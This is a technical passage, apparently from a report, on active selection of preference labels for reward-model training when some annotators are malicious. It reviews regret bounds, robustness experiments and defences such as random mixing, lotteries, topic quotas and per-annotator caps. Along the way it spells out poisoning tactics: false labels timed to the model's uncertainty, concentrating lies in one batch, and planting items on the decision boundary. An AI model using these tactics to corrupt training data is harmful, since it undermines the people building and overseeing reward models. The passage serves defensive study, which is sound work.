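Those figures leave out a factor of $1/\kappa$ on both terms, where $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a reward gap into a probability. For the Bradley-Terry curve the slope is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a tie but only 0.045 at a gap of 3, so $1/\kappa$ is about 22 if gaps can be that large. A second algorithm removes this factor from the main $\sqrt{T}$ term but not from the attack term. A strong adversary can wait for lopsided pairs, where an honest answer is nearly certain and a flipped one is very misleading. The two influential Chatbot Arena votes that Huang et al. found were upsets of this kind. So a single false label can still do harm when the gap is large, even though a majority is hard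 to reverse.

### Giving uncertain pairs less weight

The algorithm limits the damage by giving less weight to labels on pairs it knows little about. If $u$ is the model's uncertainty about a pair's reward gap, the weight on its label is

$$w = \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{u}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. Above the threshold, the weight falls in proportion as the uncertainty rises, so $w \times u$ is never more than $\tau$ and $C$ false labels can contribute at most $\tau C$ to the error. Di and colleagues set $\tau$ in proportion to $\sqrt{d}/C$, which keeps the total contribution at about the level of ordinary statistical error. The more false labels the buyer expects, the harsher the discount.

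The table applies a threshold of 0.5 to the five pairs from the first section, with their standard errors as $u$.

| Pair | Rule that selects it | $u$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: soup recipes | Most uncertain | 0.3 | 1 |
| B: inheritance tax | Parameter uncertainty | 1.4 | 0.36 |
| C: sum | Largest gap | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| D: drug dose | Zhao and Jun's rule | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| E: cover letter | None | 0.5 | 1 |

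The tax pair, which the parameter-uncertainty rule would select first, gets the largest discount. Flipping its label moved the predicted gap by 1.6 at full weight, but moves it by about 0.65 at a weight of 0.36. An honest label loses influence in the same proportion, so the protection reduces the saving that active selection was meant to provide.

The loss is limited because the discount fades as the model learns. Suppose the buyer wants to reduce the uncertainty on tax from 1.4 to 0.5 with labels on similar pairs, all with a predicted $p$ of 0.88. This takes about 33 labels at full weight and about 49 with the discount. After that, each label counts in full. The roughly 50% increase could cancel a saving factor of 1.5 and would reduce a factor of 3 to about 2.

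When choosing which two responses to show, the algorithm still adds a bonus for uncertainty to their estimated rewards. The buyer therefore gets labels where the model's estimates are most uncertain, but no single label there can change those estimates very much.

### When the buyer does not know how many labels are false

The threshold depends on $C$, which the buyer rarely knows. The method of Di and colleagues lets the buyer guess an upper limit instead. If the true number of false labels is below that limit, the regret is on the order of $d\sqrt{T}$ plus $d$ times the limit. If the true number is higher, the guarantee no longer holds. With a limit of $\sqrt{T}$, the second term is no larger than the first, so the regret stays on the order of $d\sqrt{T}$.

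A learner that doesn't know $C$ can't have a much higher limit without doing worse on clean data. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* that if such a learner is nearly optimal on clean data, a strong adversary with on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ false answers can make its regret linear. The learner then keeps making mistakes at a steady rate however many labels the buyer adds. The learner in their proof sees a numerical reward instead of a comparison, but Di and colleagues apply the result to preferences too.

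An efficient learner soon stops testing options that look bad. Suppose that in 10,000 rounds it tries an apparently poor style of answer only about 100 times. If that style is actually the best, an attacker can hide this by falsifying the results of those 100 trials. The learner then receives the same data as if the style were poor, so it does not test the style further.

A less efficient learner would test the style more often and be harder to fool. He et al. show that an algorithm with clean regret $G$ can tolerate on the order of $G/d$ false answers, and no more. The table compares a nearly optimal learner with one whose clean regret grows as $dT^{3/4}$, ignoring constants.

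| Labels | False labels that defeat a nearly optimal learner | False labels that defeat the more cautious learner |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) | about 32,000 (3.2%) |

On clean data, however, the cautious learner's regret bound is larger, by a factor of ten at 10,000 labels and about 32 at a million.

The tolerable share of malicious labels falls as the order grows, so a larger budget does not protect against an attacker who controls a fixed share. If 0.5% of labels are malicious, an order of 10,000 labels contains 50 of them, which is below the limit of 100. An order of a million contains 5,000, which is five times the limit of 1,000. Knowing $C$ would prevent a complete failure here, but the attack term would still be $0.005dT$, so the average regret per label would eventually stop falling.

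If the number of false labels is fixed, knowing an upper limit on it helps a great deal, because the regret per round then shrinks toward zero as long as $C$ grows more slowly than $T$. A cap on the number of labels one account can supply gives the buyer such a limit, provided the attacker can't open more accounts.

The impossibility result also depends on what the attacker sees. He et al. describe a method for an unknown $C$ that works when the attacker must commit to a lie before seeing which option the learner chose. This condition is hard to meet with human labels, because annotators see the pair before they answer. The method might work against someone who tampers with an automated judge in advance.

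### Judging a model by its worst answers

Some buyers care more about rare bad outcomes than about the average. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, extend the weighting method to this goal. Their learner tries to maximise the average reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. The regret is on the order of

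$$d\sqrt{\frac{T}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\alpha}$$

leaving out $\kappa$ again. For a buyer who looks only at the worst 1%, the noise in honest labels counts ten times as much as it does for the average, but the attack counts a hundred times as much. An attacker can aim false labels at exactly the outcomes that make up the bad tail. So a malicious share that is tolerable for a general chat model may be too high for one that the buyer judges by its most dangerous answers.

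Ni and Lai tested the method in a small simulation with nine possible policies, 6,000 comparisons and 20 flipped labels, looking at the worst 20% of outcomes. Under four kinds of attack, the weighted learner had an average regret of about 2,600 to 2,700, compared with about 5,400 to 5,500 for a version that allowed for the same number of false labels but weighted all labels equally.

A third learner ignored the possibility of attack and sometimes had lower regret than either of the other two because it was less cautious. But its confidence intervals became less reliable as the attack grew. With known dynamics and 80 flipped labels, the intervals did not contain the true reward parameters for the whole run in any trial. A buyer who uses such intervals to decide when to stop labelling a pair could stop on the wrong answer.

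### Why low regret does not mean few labels

A buyer of training data pays the same for a label whether the annotator reads good or bad answers, so the buyer has little reason to avoid bad ones. Regret, however, increases with every poor response the learner shows. A company that collects comparisons from its own customers does have a reason to avoid bad answers, so regret is a better measure for it.

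The difference can reverse the ranking of two sampling rules. Double Thompson sampling keeps regret low because it usually shows two excellent responses, but it did worse than random pairs in the experiments by Melikidze and colleagues. The reversed version would have much higher regret, yet it produced far better training data.

Random sampling has linear regret by design because it keeps showing poor responses. A buyer can't use a regret bound to judge whether random labels would train a good reward model, or whether an attacker could ruin that model.

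A regret bound gives a rough limit on the number of labels needed to find good responses. To bring the average regret per round below $\varepsilon$, the learner needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds for honest noise and $dC/\varepsilon$ for the attack. With 10 features and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, that is 10,000 rounds plus up to 100 more for every false label. The classification results gave only a few extra labels per false one, but they assumed an attacker who can't react to the queries. The figure of 100 is a worst case against a strong adversary, and it applies to finding the best responses rather than to predicting every comparison. The lower figure is not safe to rely on when annotators can choose their tasks or watch the queries.

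## Checking it against experiments with wrong labels

The theorems describe the most harm an attacker could do, and the harm calculation uses synthetic pools. A buyer also needs to know how well real learners perform when some labels are wrong. Few experiments compare active and random selection with wrong labels. The wrong labels in these experiments mostly simulate careless annotators or difficult items rather than malice, and the most thorough comparison uses tabular classification data rather than preference pairs.

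### Random errors and errors on hard cases

In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) compared random sampling with the most-uncertain rule on three public two-class datasets of breast tumours, banknotes and telescope signals. The learner was logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of features through the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model. Each trial started with 20 labels and added five at a time up to 120. Uy repeated every condition with 100 seeds and, for each seed, gave both rules the same pool, test items and starting labels.

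The main score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, averaged as the number of labels grew from 20 to 120. With clean labels, active selection led by 1.77 percentage points on tumours, 1.45 on banknotes and 1.09 on telescope signals.

Uy then added two kinds of errors, neither simulating malicious annotators. Random errors flipped every label with the same probability, up to 30%. Hard-case errors had the same average rate but were more likely on difficult items, with the probability of a flip always below 45%. A separate model, which the learner had no access to, rated each item's difficulty. If the average error rate is 10% and the average difficulty is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, Uy's formula flips about 2% of labels on the easiest items and about 40% on the hardest.

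Active selection had a positive average lead over random selection on all three datasets at every error rate. On the tumour data, at error rates from 2.5% to 20%, hard-case errors reduced that lead by 0.84 to 1.26 points more than random errors did. Uy found no such difference on the other two datasets. With 30% hard-case errors on the tumour data, active selection was 0.24 points behind at 120 labels, but the 95% interval ran from −1.33 to 0.91, so the two methods may have performed equally well.

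In Uy's experiments, the 20 starting labels were always correct, and the errors in later labels were random rather than malicious. The clean start protected the learner at the stage when false labels can misdirect all the later queries. In a run with 35 labels, only 15 could be wrong, so even a 30% random error rate would produce only four or five errors, or about 13% of the total. A buyer could get the same protection by asking trusted annotators to label the first batch. Without that precaution, Uy's results are weak evidence about an attacker who gives false labels early.

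Uy extended the run on clean tumour data to 400 labels. Active sampling's lead over random sampling peaked at 2.47 points at 35 labels and fell to 0.27 at 400. Some of this decline was unavoidable because the pool held only about 455 items. By 400 labels, each method had used nearly nine-tenths of the pool, so the two training sets were almost the same. A buyer who labels a small fraction of a large pool wouldn't have this problem, though random sampling might still catch up for other reasons.

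The choice of score also mattered. On clean telescope data at 120 labels, active selection was 1.12 points ahead of random sampling on balanced accuracy. But when Uy set the threshold so that at most 1% of background events passed as signals, the share of real signals found was 3.20 points lower with active selection. With a limit of 10%, it was 9.23 points lower. A rule that chooses items near the boundary may leave the model worse at ranking items far from it. A buyer who uses a reward model to pick the best of many responses needs the top responses ranked correctly, so the pilot should measure that as well as accuracy on pairs.

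### The number of errors and where they fall

Errors on hard items could hurt active selection for two reasons. The rule selects hard items, so it collects more wrong labels. Wrong labels near the boundary might also do more damage than the same number elsewhere. Uy designed a control to separate these explanations.

Suppose 10% of the pool's labels are wrong, but 15% of the labels that active selection collects are wrong because it prefers hard items. Uy would then run the same selection rule again with random errors at a rate of 15%, so that the learner receives about as many wrong labels, but spread across easy and hard items. If the learner does better than in the first run, the location of the errors matters as well as their number. Uy set the rate for each seed from the average error rate of the other 99 seeds, so the rates matched only on average across runs.

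At 120 labels, none of the 24 comparisons showed significant extra harm from hard-case errors after correcting for the number of tests. Two comparisons on the telescope data showed less harm from hard-case errors than from random ones. With the share of wrong labels matched, the learner scored 1.38 points higher with hard-case errors when the pool's error rate was 10%, and 1.89 points higher when it was 15%.

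Uy doesn't identify the cause. It may be that the loss function gives extra weight to labels that contradict a confident prediction. Random errors often fall on easy items, where they get more weight than errors on near-ties. But a null result doesn't prove that where errors occur never matters, and Uy's errors always left the correct label more likely than the wrong one.

### When the errors follow the model's own uncertainty

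In *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025) got a less favourable result for active selection. They compared random sampling with entropy sampling, which is the same as the most-uncertain rule when there are two classes. Simulated annotators with accuracies between 0.5 and 0.95 labelled the selected items, and the basic versions of both rules assigned items to annotators at random.

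The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect classifier. Ahadi and colleagues used two formulas to decide which labels were wrong, one much harsher than the other.

| Dataset | Random, milder errors | Active, milder errors | Random, harsher errors | Active, harsher errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.404 | 0.364 | 0.230 | 0.205 |
| Radar signals | 0.907 | 0.915 | 0.099 | 0.108 |
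| Sonar | 0.718 | 0.706 | 0.302 | 0.179 |
| Spam | 0.904 | 0.879 | 0.230 | 0.143 |
| Forest cover | 0.396 | 0.388 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

Ahadi and colleagues write that random sampling did better on every dataset under the milder errors, but by their scores it did better on only four of the five. Under the harsher errors it did better on three, but both sampling rules produced nearly useless classifiers.

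The way they simulated errors probably explains much of the disagreement with Uy. In the milder version, the noise score for a label is

$$e\,(1-a)$$

where $e$ is the model's current entropy for the item and $a$ is the annotator's accuracy. If the score reaches 0.2, the label is always wrong. Otherwise it is always right. With two classes, $e$ can't exceed about 0.69, so an annotator whose accuracy is above 0.71 never makes a mistake. One whose accuracy is 0.5 is wrong whenever $e$ is at least 0.4, which means whenever the model gives its preferred class less than about 86%. On an item that the model considers a coin toss, nearly half of the annotators would be certain to give the wrong label. Under the harsher formula about five in six would, so the majority of answers on such items would be wrong.

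The simulation also makes an annotator's answer depend on when the learner asks. Active selection requests each label when the model is most uncertain, which is also when the simulated annotator is most likely to be wrong. Random sampling may reach the same item later, when the model has become confident and the same annotator answers correctly. Real annotators don't become more accurate because a model has learned something, so this effect is partly an artefact. However, an attacker who can reproduce the model's scores could create the same pattern by lying where the model is unsure and answering honestly elsewhere.

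Active selection also had less to gain in this experiment because Ahadi and colleagues labelled about 70% of the training pool on the five datasets, so both rules selected many of the same items. Their learners were ensembles of decision trees, while Uy used logistic regression and readjusted the regularisation at every budget to limit overfitting. Either difference could have contributed, and neither study isolates its effect.

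When errors were modelled on real people, active selection did better than random sampling instead. Ahadi and colleagues used a set of 700 music clips that 44 paid crowd workers had labelled by genre. Active selection with random assignment scored 0.671, against 0.650 for random sampling. The workers had supplied fewer than a tenth of the possible answers, so most of the labels in the experiment came from a model fitted to their behaviour. Even so, such errors seem much less damaging than errors that always occur on hard items.

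Ahadi and colleagues also propose a defence, which gives the most uncertain items to the most accurate annotators and skips any assignment whose noise score is too high. It had the best score on four of the five datasets under the milder errors and on all five under the harsher ones. But they set the limit for skipping at 0.2, the same value at which a simulated label became wrong, so the method could avoid almost every false label. On the music data, where the errors did not follow that cutoff, it scored 0.682 and did not come first. Measured accuracy also doesn't reliably identify malicious annotators, because they can answer honestly until they receive the hard items.

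### Simulated teachers who make mistakes

Preference experiments with wrong labels come mostly from robotics. A program compares two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the one with the higher true reward, and the learner has to recover that reward from the answers. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built around such programs, which it calls teachers. One teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model and often errs when the two clips have similar rewards. Another reverses the correct answer 10% of the time.

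The two kinds of error resemble the honest and malicious annotators in the harm calculation. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that the Bradley-Terry teacher is noisy but unbiased, while the mistaken teacher corrupts easy and hard comparisons alike. A teacher who reverses 10% of answers therefore has the same effect as untargeted malicious annotators who supply 10% of the labels and reverse them all.

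Lee and colleagues compared several query rules on a four-legged walking robot, with 1,000 or 2,000 queries and ten runs each. The rules that selected uncertain pairs did best, whether they measured uncertainty by entropy or by disagreement among several reward models. A rule that selected for variety did no better than random sampling. When the teacher marked similar clips as ties, the uncertainty rules produced more ties than the others but still trained the robot better.

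They present this as an overall finding and do not separately discuss how the rules ranked under the mistaken teacher. Their wider tests all used disagreement queries, and the robots often performed poorly when the teacher gave wrong answers. Later work gives mixed support for active queries. *S-EPOA* (2024) uses disagreement queries for three older methods because those queries performed best, while *LEMUR* (2026) reports only a modest gain from entropy queries over random ones. Neither result shows how the gap between the rules changes as the error rate rises.

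### The same share of false answers in different places

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the placement of false answers more directly. They kept the share of false answers fixed and changed which pairs received them. In one condition the false answers fell at random, and in another they all fell on the pairs closest to a tie under the current reward model.

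A third condition was close to hostile. It put false answers on the pairs where the model's predictions already favoured the wrong response, so that they would look plausible and get past a filter that removes suspicious labels. Choosing those pairs requires knowing both the right answers and the model's current predictions, so this represents a strong adversary. The false answers were not chosen to teach the robot any particular behaviour, though.

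The table shows the robot's final return as a percentage of its return under the same number of random errors. Figures below 100% mean the placement of the errors did extra harm.

| Task | Near-ties, 10% false | Adversarial, 10% false | Near-ties, 30% false | Adversarial, 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 108% | 106% | 137% | 152% |
| Running | 84% | 87% | 38% | 86% |
| Four-legged walking | 80% | 88% | 62% | 27% |
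| Pressing a button | 84% | 81% | 31% | 26% |
| Hammering | 63% | 55% | 36% | 34% |
| Sweeping an object | 69% | 41% | 94% | 5% |

The placement of the wrong labels did extra harm on five of the six tasks and helped on two-legged walking. Each figure is an average of five runs that often varied widely, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gaps on the button and hammer tasks are hard to attribute to chance. Some of the damage may also be specific to the filter, which is poor at detecting false answers that agree with the model. Li and colleagues tested another method without a filter and found that errors on near-ties sometimes did more harm than random errors and sometimes less.

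These results seem to contradict Uy's null result. They probably differ because Li and colleagues made every answer in the chosen group of pairs false. Uy always kept the probability of an error below one half, so additional labels on similar items would eventually favour the right answer. When all the answers on the near-ties are false, more labels of the same kind only reinforce the mistake. A buyer can therefore learn more from the highest share of false labels in any group of similar pairs than from the average over the whole order.

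Li and colleagues compared kinds of error, not query rules, so their results can't show whether random sampling would have suffered less.

### A method that expects some false answers

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines active queries with a defence against wrong labels. The method keeps several candidate reward models and requests labels for pairs on which their predictions differ. In the usual settings, it has 16 candidates, requests a label only when at least five differ from the rest, and collects labels in batches of ten.

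Xie and colleagues assume a maximum share of false answers per batch. If that maximum is 20%, their method keeps a candidate that matches at least eight of the ten answers. They prove that the method never discards the true reward as long as no batch exceeds the maximum. If it instead discarded every candidate that contradicted any answer, one false answer would permanently eliminate the true reward, as happened to the right model in the early-attack example.

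In the tests, a program flipped randomly chosen answers within each batch, so the errors were neither malicious nor concentrated on hard pairs. The table shows average returns over five runs. The baseline also learns its reward from preferences but, unlike the tested method, does not allow for errors.

| Task | Baseline, no errors | Baseline, 30% false | Batch cutting, no errors | Batch cutting, 30% false |
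|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 143 | 43 | 138 | 111 |
| Walking | 444 | 277 | 459 | 417 |
| Standing up | 107 | 69 | 135 | 107 |

In these tests the learner's allowance matched the true error rate, which a buyer wouldn't know. Xie and colleagues also varied the allowance on the walking task while keeping 20% of the answers false. Performance dropped sharply when the learner allowed for no errors, but changed little when it allowed for 30%. Overestimating the error rate therefore looks safer than underestimating it, though Xie and colleagues expect a larger allowance to require more queries.

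The limit applies to every batch, so an attacker can break the guarantee by concentrating false answers in one batch. If the allowance is two, three false answers are enough. This can also happen by chance. If each answer independently has a 20% probability of being false, about a third of ten-answer batches will contain three or more false ones. The share of false answers would vary less in larger batches, but an attacker could still concentrate false answers in one of them.

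Xie and colleagues found that disagreement queries made learning faster, but they tested this only with correct answers. The experiment with wrong labels shows that an active learner can tolerate many random errors. It doesn't show whether an active learner tolerates them better than one that samples at random.

### The missing experiment

No study appears to have varied the selection rule, the share of malicious annotators and the attacker's targeting together. The closest test of active learning under attack is the image attack by Zhi and colleagues, in which the annotators were honest. The closest study on preference labels, by Li and colleagues, did not compare selection rules. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap because it can reuse preference labels that people have already given.

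The pool should be much larger than the budget, so that the two rules don't converge just because they run out of items. The Reddit summaries that Melo and colleagues used would allow budgets of up to about 8,000 labels, or under 9% of the pool. A fixed pool also gives active selection a reasonable chance of saving labels. Oh and colleagues did not find such savings with a model's own responses. The experimenter would train a separate reward model on the whole pool to estimate each pair's honest preference rate. As in Uy's design, the learner would never see these estimates.

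The main conditions would be:

- **Selection rule:** random sampling, the most-uncertain rule, the parameter-uncertainty rule and the large-gap rule.
- **Malicious share:** 0%, 0.5%, 2%, 5% and 10%.
- **Targeting:** none, near-ties only, or one chosen topic.
- **Behaviour:** reversers or partisans.

Combining four nonzero shares, three kinds of targeting and two behaviours gives 24 attacks. Adding the clean condition makes 25 conditions per rule, or 100 across the four rules. The attacker would have to act inside the loop, seeing each query as it arrives.

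A small lead is hard to detect with few seeds. Even with 100 seeds, Uy's 95% interval for the clean lead on telescope data ran from 0.44 to 1.70 points. With 20 seeds, the interval would be more than twice as wide and would probably include zero. Using 100 seeds for each of the 100 conditions would require 10,000 runs, compared with 12,800 trials in Uy's study. If each run trained a small network on top of a frozen language model and took five minutes, the total would be about 830 hours on one GPU.

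For each run, the experimenter should record accuracy on a random set of clean test pairs, accuracy on the attacked topic, and how often the model's output favors the attacker's side. They could then use the learning curves to calculate the saving factor at each malicious share and find the share at which it falls to 1. It would also help to record the false labels each rule collects and repeat Uy's control, which gives the active learner the same number of false labels at random. That would show whether a buyer should focus on reducing the number of false labels or on preventing attackers from choosing their pairs.

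Two smaller sets of runs would cover the remaining threats. One would fix the number of false labels at 250 rather than their share. The other would put all the false labels in the first batch, with and without a clean starting set, to test whether random sampling recovers from an early attack while active selection does not.

If the harm calculation is right, active selection should keep most of its saving against 5% untargeted reversers. Partisans should erase the saving of the most-uncertain rule at a lower malicious share than that of the large-gap rule. For the most-uncertain rule, that share may be near 9% if many of the near-ties concern the same preference. If the large-gap rule loses its saving at the same share, the proportion of near-ties in the training data is a poor guide to the risk, and a buyer should stop using it to choose between rules.

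## Mixing active, random and stratified queries

Until someone runs that experiment, a buyer can hedge by mixing active and random selection. They can spend part of the budget on random pairs, choose randomly among the top-ranked pairs, set quotas by topic, or give every pair a minimum chance of selection. These mixtures differ in how many labels they need and which attackers they weaken.

### Spending part of the budget on random pairs

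The simplest mixture spends a share $r$ of the label budget on pairs drawn at random from the whole pool and the rest on actively selected pairs. If an active label is worth $s$ random ones, a budget of $n$ labels is worth about

$$n\,[(1-r)s + r]$$

random labels. With $s = 2$ and $r = 0.3$, the factor in brackets is 1.7. An order of 10,000 labels then does the work of 17,000 random ones, compared with 20,000 under active selection alone, and the buyer needs about 18% more labels to make up the difference.

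| Saving factor $s$ | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.45 | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 3.1 | 2.89 | 2.47 | 2.05 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The random share requires no extra labels when $s$ is 1, and it improves the result when $s$ is below 1, as it often seemed to be in the DPO experiments by Oh and colleagues. Even with a very large saving factor, a 30% random share never requires more than 43% extra labels, because an order 43% larger contains as many active labels as the original. The formula probably overstates the number of extra labels needed, because random labels cover parts of the pool that the active rule rarely selects from, and the last few active labels usually add less than the average one.

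In return, the random share reduces partisans' influence. In the earlier pool where a quarter of the pairs were near-ties, partisans needed 9% of the labels to reverse the majority if the rule selected only near-ties, and 38% under random sampling. A random share of 10% raises the 9% threshold to 13%, a share of 30% raises it to 20%, and a share of 50% raises it to 27%.

Random sampling also continues to collect labels on pairs where the model is confident and wrong, where early false labels can do lasting damage. This protection is modest on small topics. If 30% of 20,000 labels go to randomly chosen pairs, a topic that makes up 1% of the pool gets about 60 random labels. When 80% of honest annotators prefer the right response, those 60 labels favour it by 48 to 12, enough to cancel 36 false votes.

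Adding random queries does little against an attacker who targets one particular pair near the top of the ranking, because the active queries still include the top pairs and the attacker can predict them as easily as before.

### Mixed selection when an attacker plants items

*Adversarial Learning* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2017) tested mixed selection under attack with a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. One task used synthetic points in a plane, and the other used images of the handwritten digits 5 and 6. Each task had a pool of 210 items. The learner started with ten of them labelled for training and ten for validation, then requested one label at a time. The results are averages over ten trials.

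The attacker had access to all the learner's information and added one item to the pool before each query. The item lay exactly on the current boundary, so the most-uncertain rule would always select it. Among such items, the attacker chose the one whose label would help the learner least. Some of the planted digits looked like a 5 and a 6 printed on top of each other.

The main mixtures combined the most-uncertain rule with an expected-utility rule, which picks the item whose label is expected to most improve the model's accuracy over the whole pool. Before each query, the learner selected one of the two rules at random, using the expected-utility rule 25%, 50% or 75% of the time.

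On the digits, the most-uncertain rule alone was the best method without the attack and the worst with it. Random sampling held up under attack but did poorly without one. The mixtures did well in both conditions. Without the attack they did about as well as each other, and under attack they did better the more often they used the expected-utility rule. That rule alone learned fastest at first but selected too many items from one class and ended with a worse boundary.

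On the synthetic points, the attack hurt the rule of querying the most uncertain point for only about 15 queries. As the learner's boundary approached the correct one, the planted points also fell near the correct boundary, and their labels helped locate it.

These results apply only partly to malicious annotators, because the attacker planted items and never falsified a label. The expected-utility rule also chooses items in nearly the opposite way to the attacker, so a mixture with random sampling may do less well. The reason the mixtures worked does carry over, and *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* gives the same reason. If the learner uses the most-uncertain rule for only a quarter of its queries, it labels a planted item about a quarter as often. However, a mixture does not change the number of false labels from a contractor who falsifies a fixed share of assigned labels.

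Newer tests of mixed selection do not include an attacker. *Balancing Uncertainty and Diversity of Samples* (2026) favours an even split between images the model is uncertain about and images it is confident about, but mentions poisoning only as a possible weakness of active learning.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) mixes uniform and active sampling to estimate quantities such as a politician's approval rate or the prevalence of misinformation in headlines. Over 500 trials, active sampling alone often did worse than uniform sampling when the model's uncertainty estimates were wrong. A tuned mixture was almost never worse than either. With more data for estimating the model's errors, the best mixture moved from nearly uniform towards active. Estimating one number is much simpler than training a reward model, but a buyer could reasonably do something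 similar, starting with a large share of random queries and reducing it after each delivery. This would also limit an attacker's control over the early queries.

### Drawing pairs by lottery from the top of the ranking

The buyer can make individual queries harder to predict by drawing at random from the top of the ranking. Suppose the pool holds 100,000 pairs and the budget is 5,000 labels. If the buyer draws the 5,000 from the 20,000 highest-ranked pairs, the chance of labelling a pair near the top falls from nearly 100% to 25%. With a malicious share of 2%, its chance of getting a malicious label falls from 2% to 0.5%, compared with 0.1% under random sampling. An attacker who plants items would need to plant about four times as many to get the same number labelled.

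The 25% chance of selection applies only to a single draw. If the buyer retrains between six deliveries and each time draws a quarter of the current top pairs, a pair that stays near the top has a $1 - 0.75^6$, or 82%, chance of selection in at least one round. To avoid this, the buyer can choose a quarter of the pool at random once, before the first round, keep the choice secret, and run ordinary active selection within it. The other pairs then never get a label, however high they rank. This weakens active selection only slightly more than repeated draws do, because the top 5,000 of a random 25,000 pairs come mostly from the top 20,000 of the whole pool.

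*Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning* (Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) studies lotteries as a way to reduce the number of labels needed. One of its methods draws each pair with probability proportional to its score raised to a power $\beta$. This is random sampling when $\beta$ is zero and approaches ordinary top-ranked selection as $\beta$ grows. The table shows this method applied to the five example pairs, using the parameter-uncertainty score.

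| Pair | Score | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: soup recipes | 0.022 | 20% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| B: inheritance tax | 0.206 | 20% | 48% | 78% |
| C: sum | 0.016 | 20% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| D: drug dose | 0.150 | 20% | 35% | 22% |
| E: cover letter | 0.037 | 20% | 9% | 0.1% |

In image classification tests, these lotteries reached higher accuracy than taking the top-ranked items. Kirsch and colleagues explain that a ranking goes out of date as labels arrive. After a few labels on tax, other highly ranked tax pairs are much less useful, but top-ranked selection has already chosen them for the same batch. A lottery spreads the labels out. Choosing a batch of ten images by lottery took 0.2 seconds, against 566 seconds for a method that calculates how much the items overlap.

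A lottery may therefore require no extra labels when batches are large. Melo and colleagues saw the same problem of near-duplicates in preference data, so a buyer who receives about 3,300 labels per delivery could plausibly benefit. With small batches, the number of extra labels depends on how quickly pairs become less useful down the ranking, which a pilot can measure. *Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning* (2025) lists lotteries and top-ranked selection as two of the most widely used approaches.

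The image attack by Zhi and colleagues shows how much an attacker can gain when the selection rule is predictable. On one dataset, random sampling selected about 9% of the planted images by the end of training, while the entropy rule selected 89%, nearly all of them in the first round. The planted images were 0.5% of the pool but made up about 45% of that first batch. A related rule, which compares the probabilities of the two most likely classes, selected 36% of the planted images, because the attacker had tuned them to score highly on entropy.

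Zhi and colleagues suggest randomising or combining acquisition rules as a defence, but they did not test it. Combining their three rules would not help with preference labels, because with only two possible answers all three rank pairs by how close $\hat p$ is to one half, and so give the same order. A buyer would have to combine rules that rank pairs differently, such as the parameter-uncertainty and large-gap rules. Keeping the model private may be just as useful. When the attacker tuned the images on a different model, the uncertainty rules selected them about as often as random sampling did.

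A lottery gives little protection against partisans who supply a fixed share of the labels. If the acquisition rule favours near-ties, the top 20,000 pairs may contain almost as high a proportion of near-ties as the top 5,000.

### Topic quotas and limits on each annotator

An attacker who wants to corrupt a whole topic doesn't need to predict which pairs will be selected. In the earlier example, random sampling collected 50 tax labels in an order of 5,000 labels, and 40 of those 50 (80%) were one contractor's false labels. Active selection diluted them with more honest labels, but only because the model was uncertain about tax.

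A minimum quota removes this dependence on the model. If the buyer reserves 250 labels for tax, the 40 false ones make up 16% of them. Compared with random sampling, this takes 200 labels, or 4% of the order, away from other topics.

A maximum quota protects against planted items, which took up every query in the experiment by Müller and Böttinger. If every planted item concerned tax and the buyer capped tax at 250 labels, they could take up at most 5% of an order of 5,000 labels. The quota works only if the attacker can't disguise planted items as belonging to other topics.

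Quotas alone don't limit how many false labels one person can place on a topic, so the buyer also needs a cap per annotator. With a cap of 5%, nobody can give more than 12 of the 250 tax labels, so the contractor with 40 false labels can use only 12 of them on tax.

The cap requires no extra labels, but it needs at least twenty qualified annotators for each topic, which may be expensive or impossible in a specialist field. It also fails if annotators work together. Ten colluding annotators could still supply 48% of the tax labels, so the buyer should also set a limit for each team or vendor. On an open platform, the cap helps only if new accounts are hard to get.

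Spreading a topic over more annotators also makes them easier to compare. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* describes an algorithm that estimates each worker's skill and whether they are honest from a batch of many workers' answers. Tasks with known answers help it find the malicious workers. A buyer would need several annotators to judge some of the same pairs, preferably pairs with an honest preference rate near 0.95, where false labels stand out.

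Within each topic, the buyer can draw pairs at random or use active selection. Active selection keeps some of the saving from choosing good pairs, which random draws give up, but it leaves the top pairs on each topic predictable unless the buyer adds some randomness to the selection.

### Minimum query probabilities and importance weights

The buyer can also give every pair some minimum probability of selection. Attackers then can't steer the learner completely away from a topic, because honest labels on it will keep arriving.

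Even with this minimum, the labelled pairs don't represent the pool. Suppose the buyer has 4,000 hard pairs and 16,000 easy ones. The buyer labels every hard pair, and labels each easy pair with probability 0.05, which gives about 800 labelled easy pairs. Easy pairs are 80% of the pool but only about 17% of the labelled pairs.

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, correct this bias by giving each label the weight

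$$w = \frac{1}{\pi}$$

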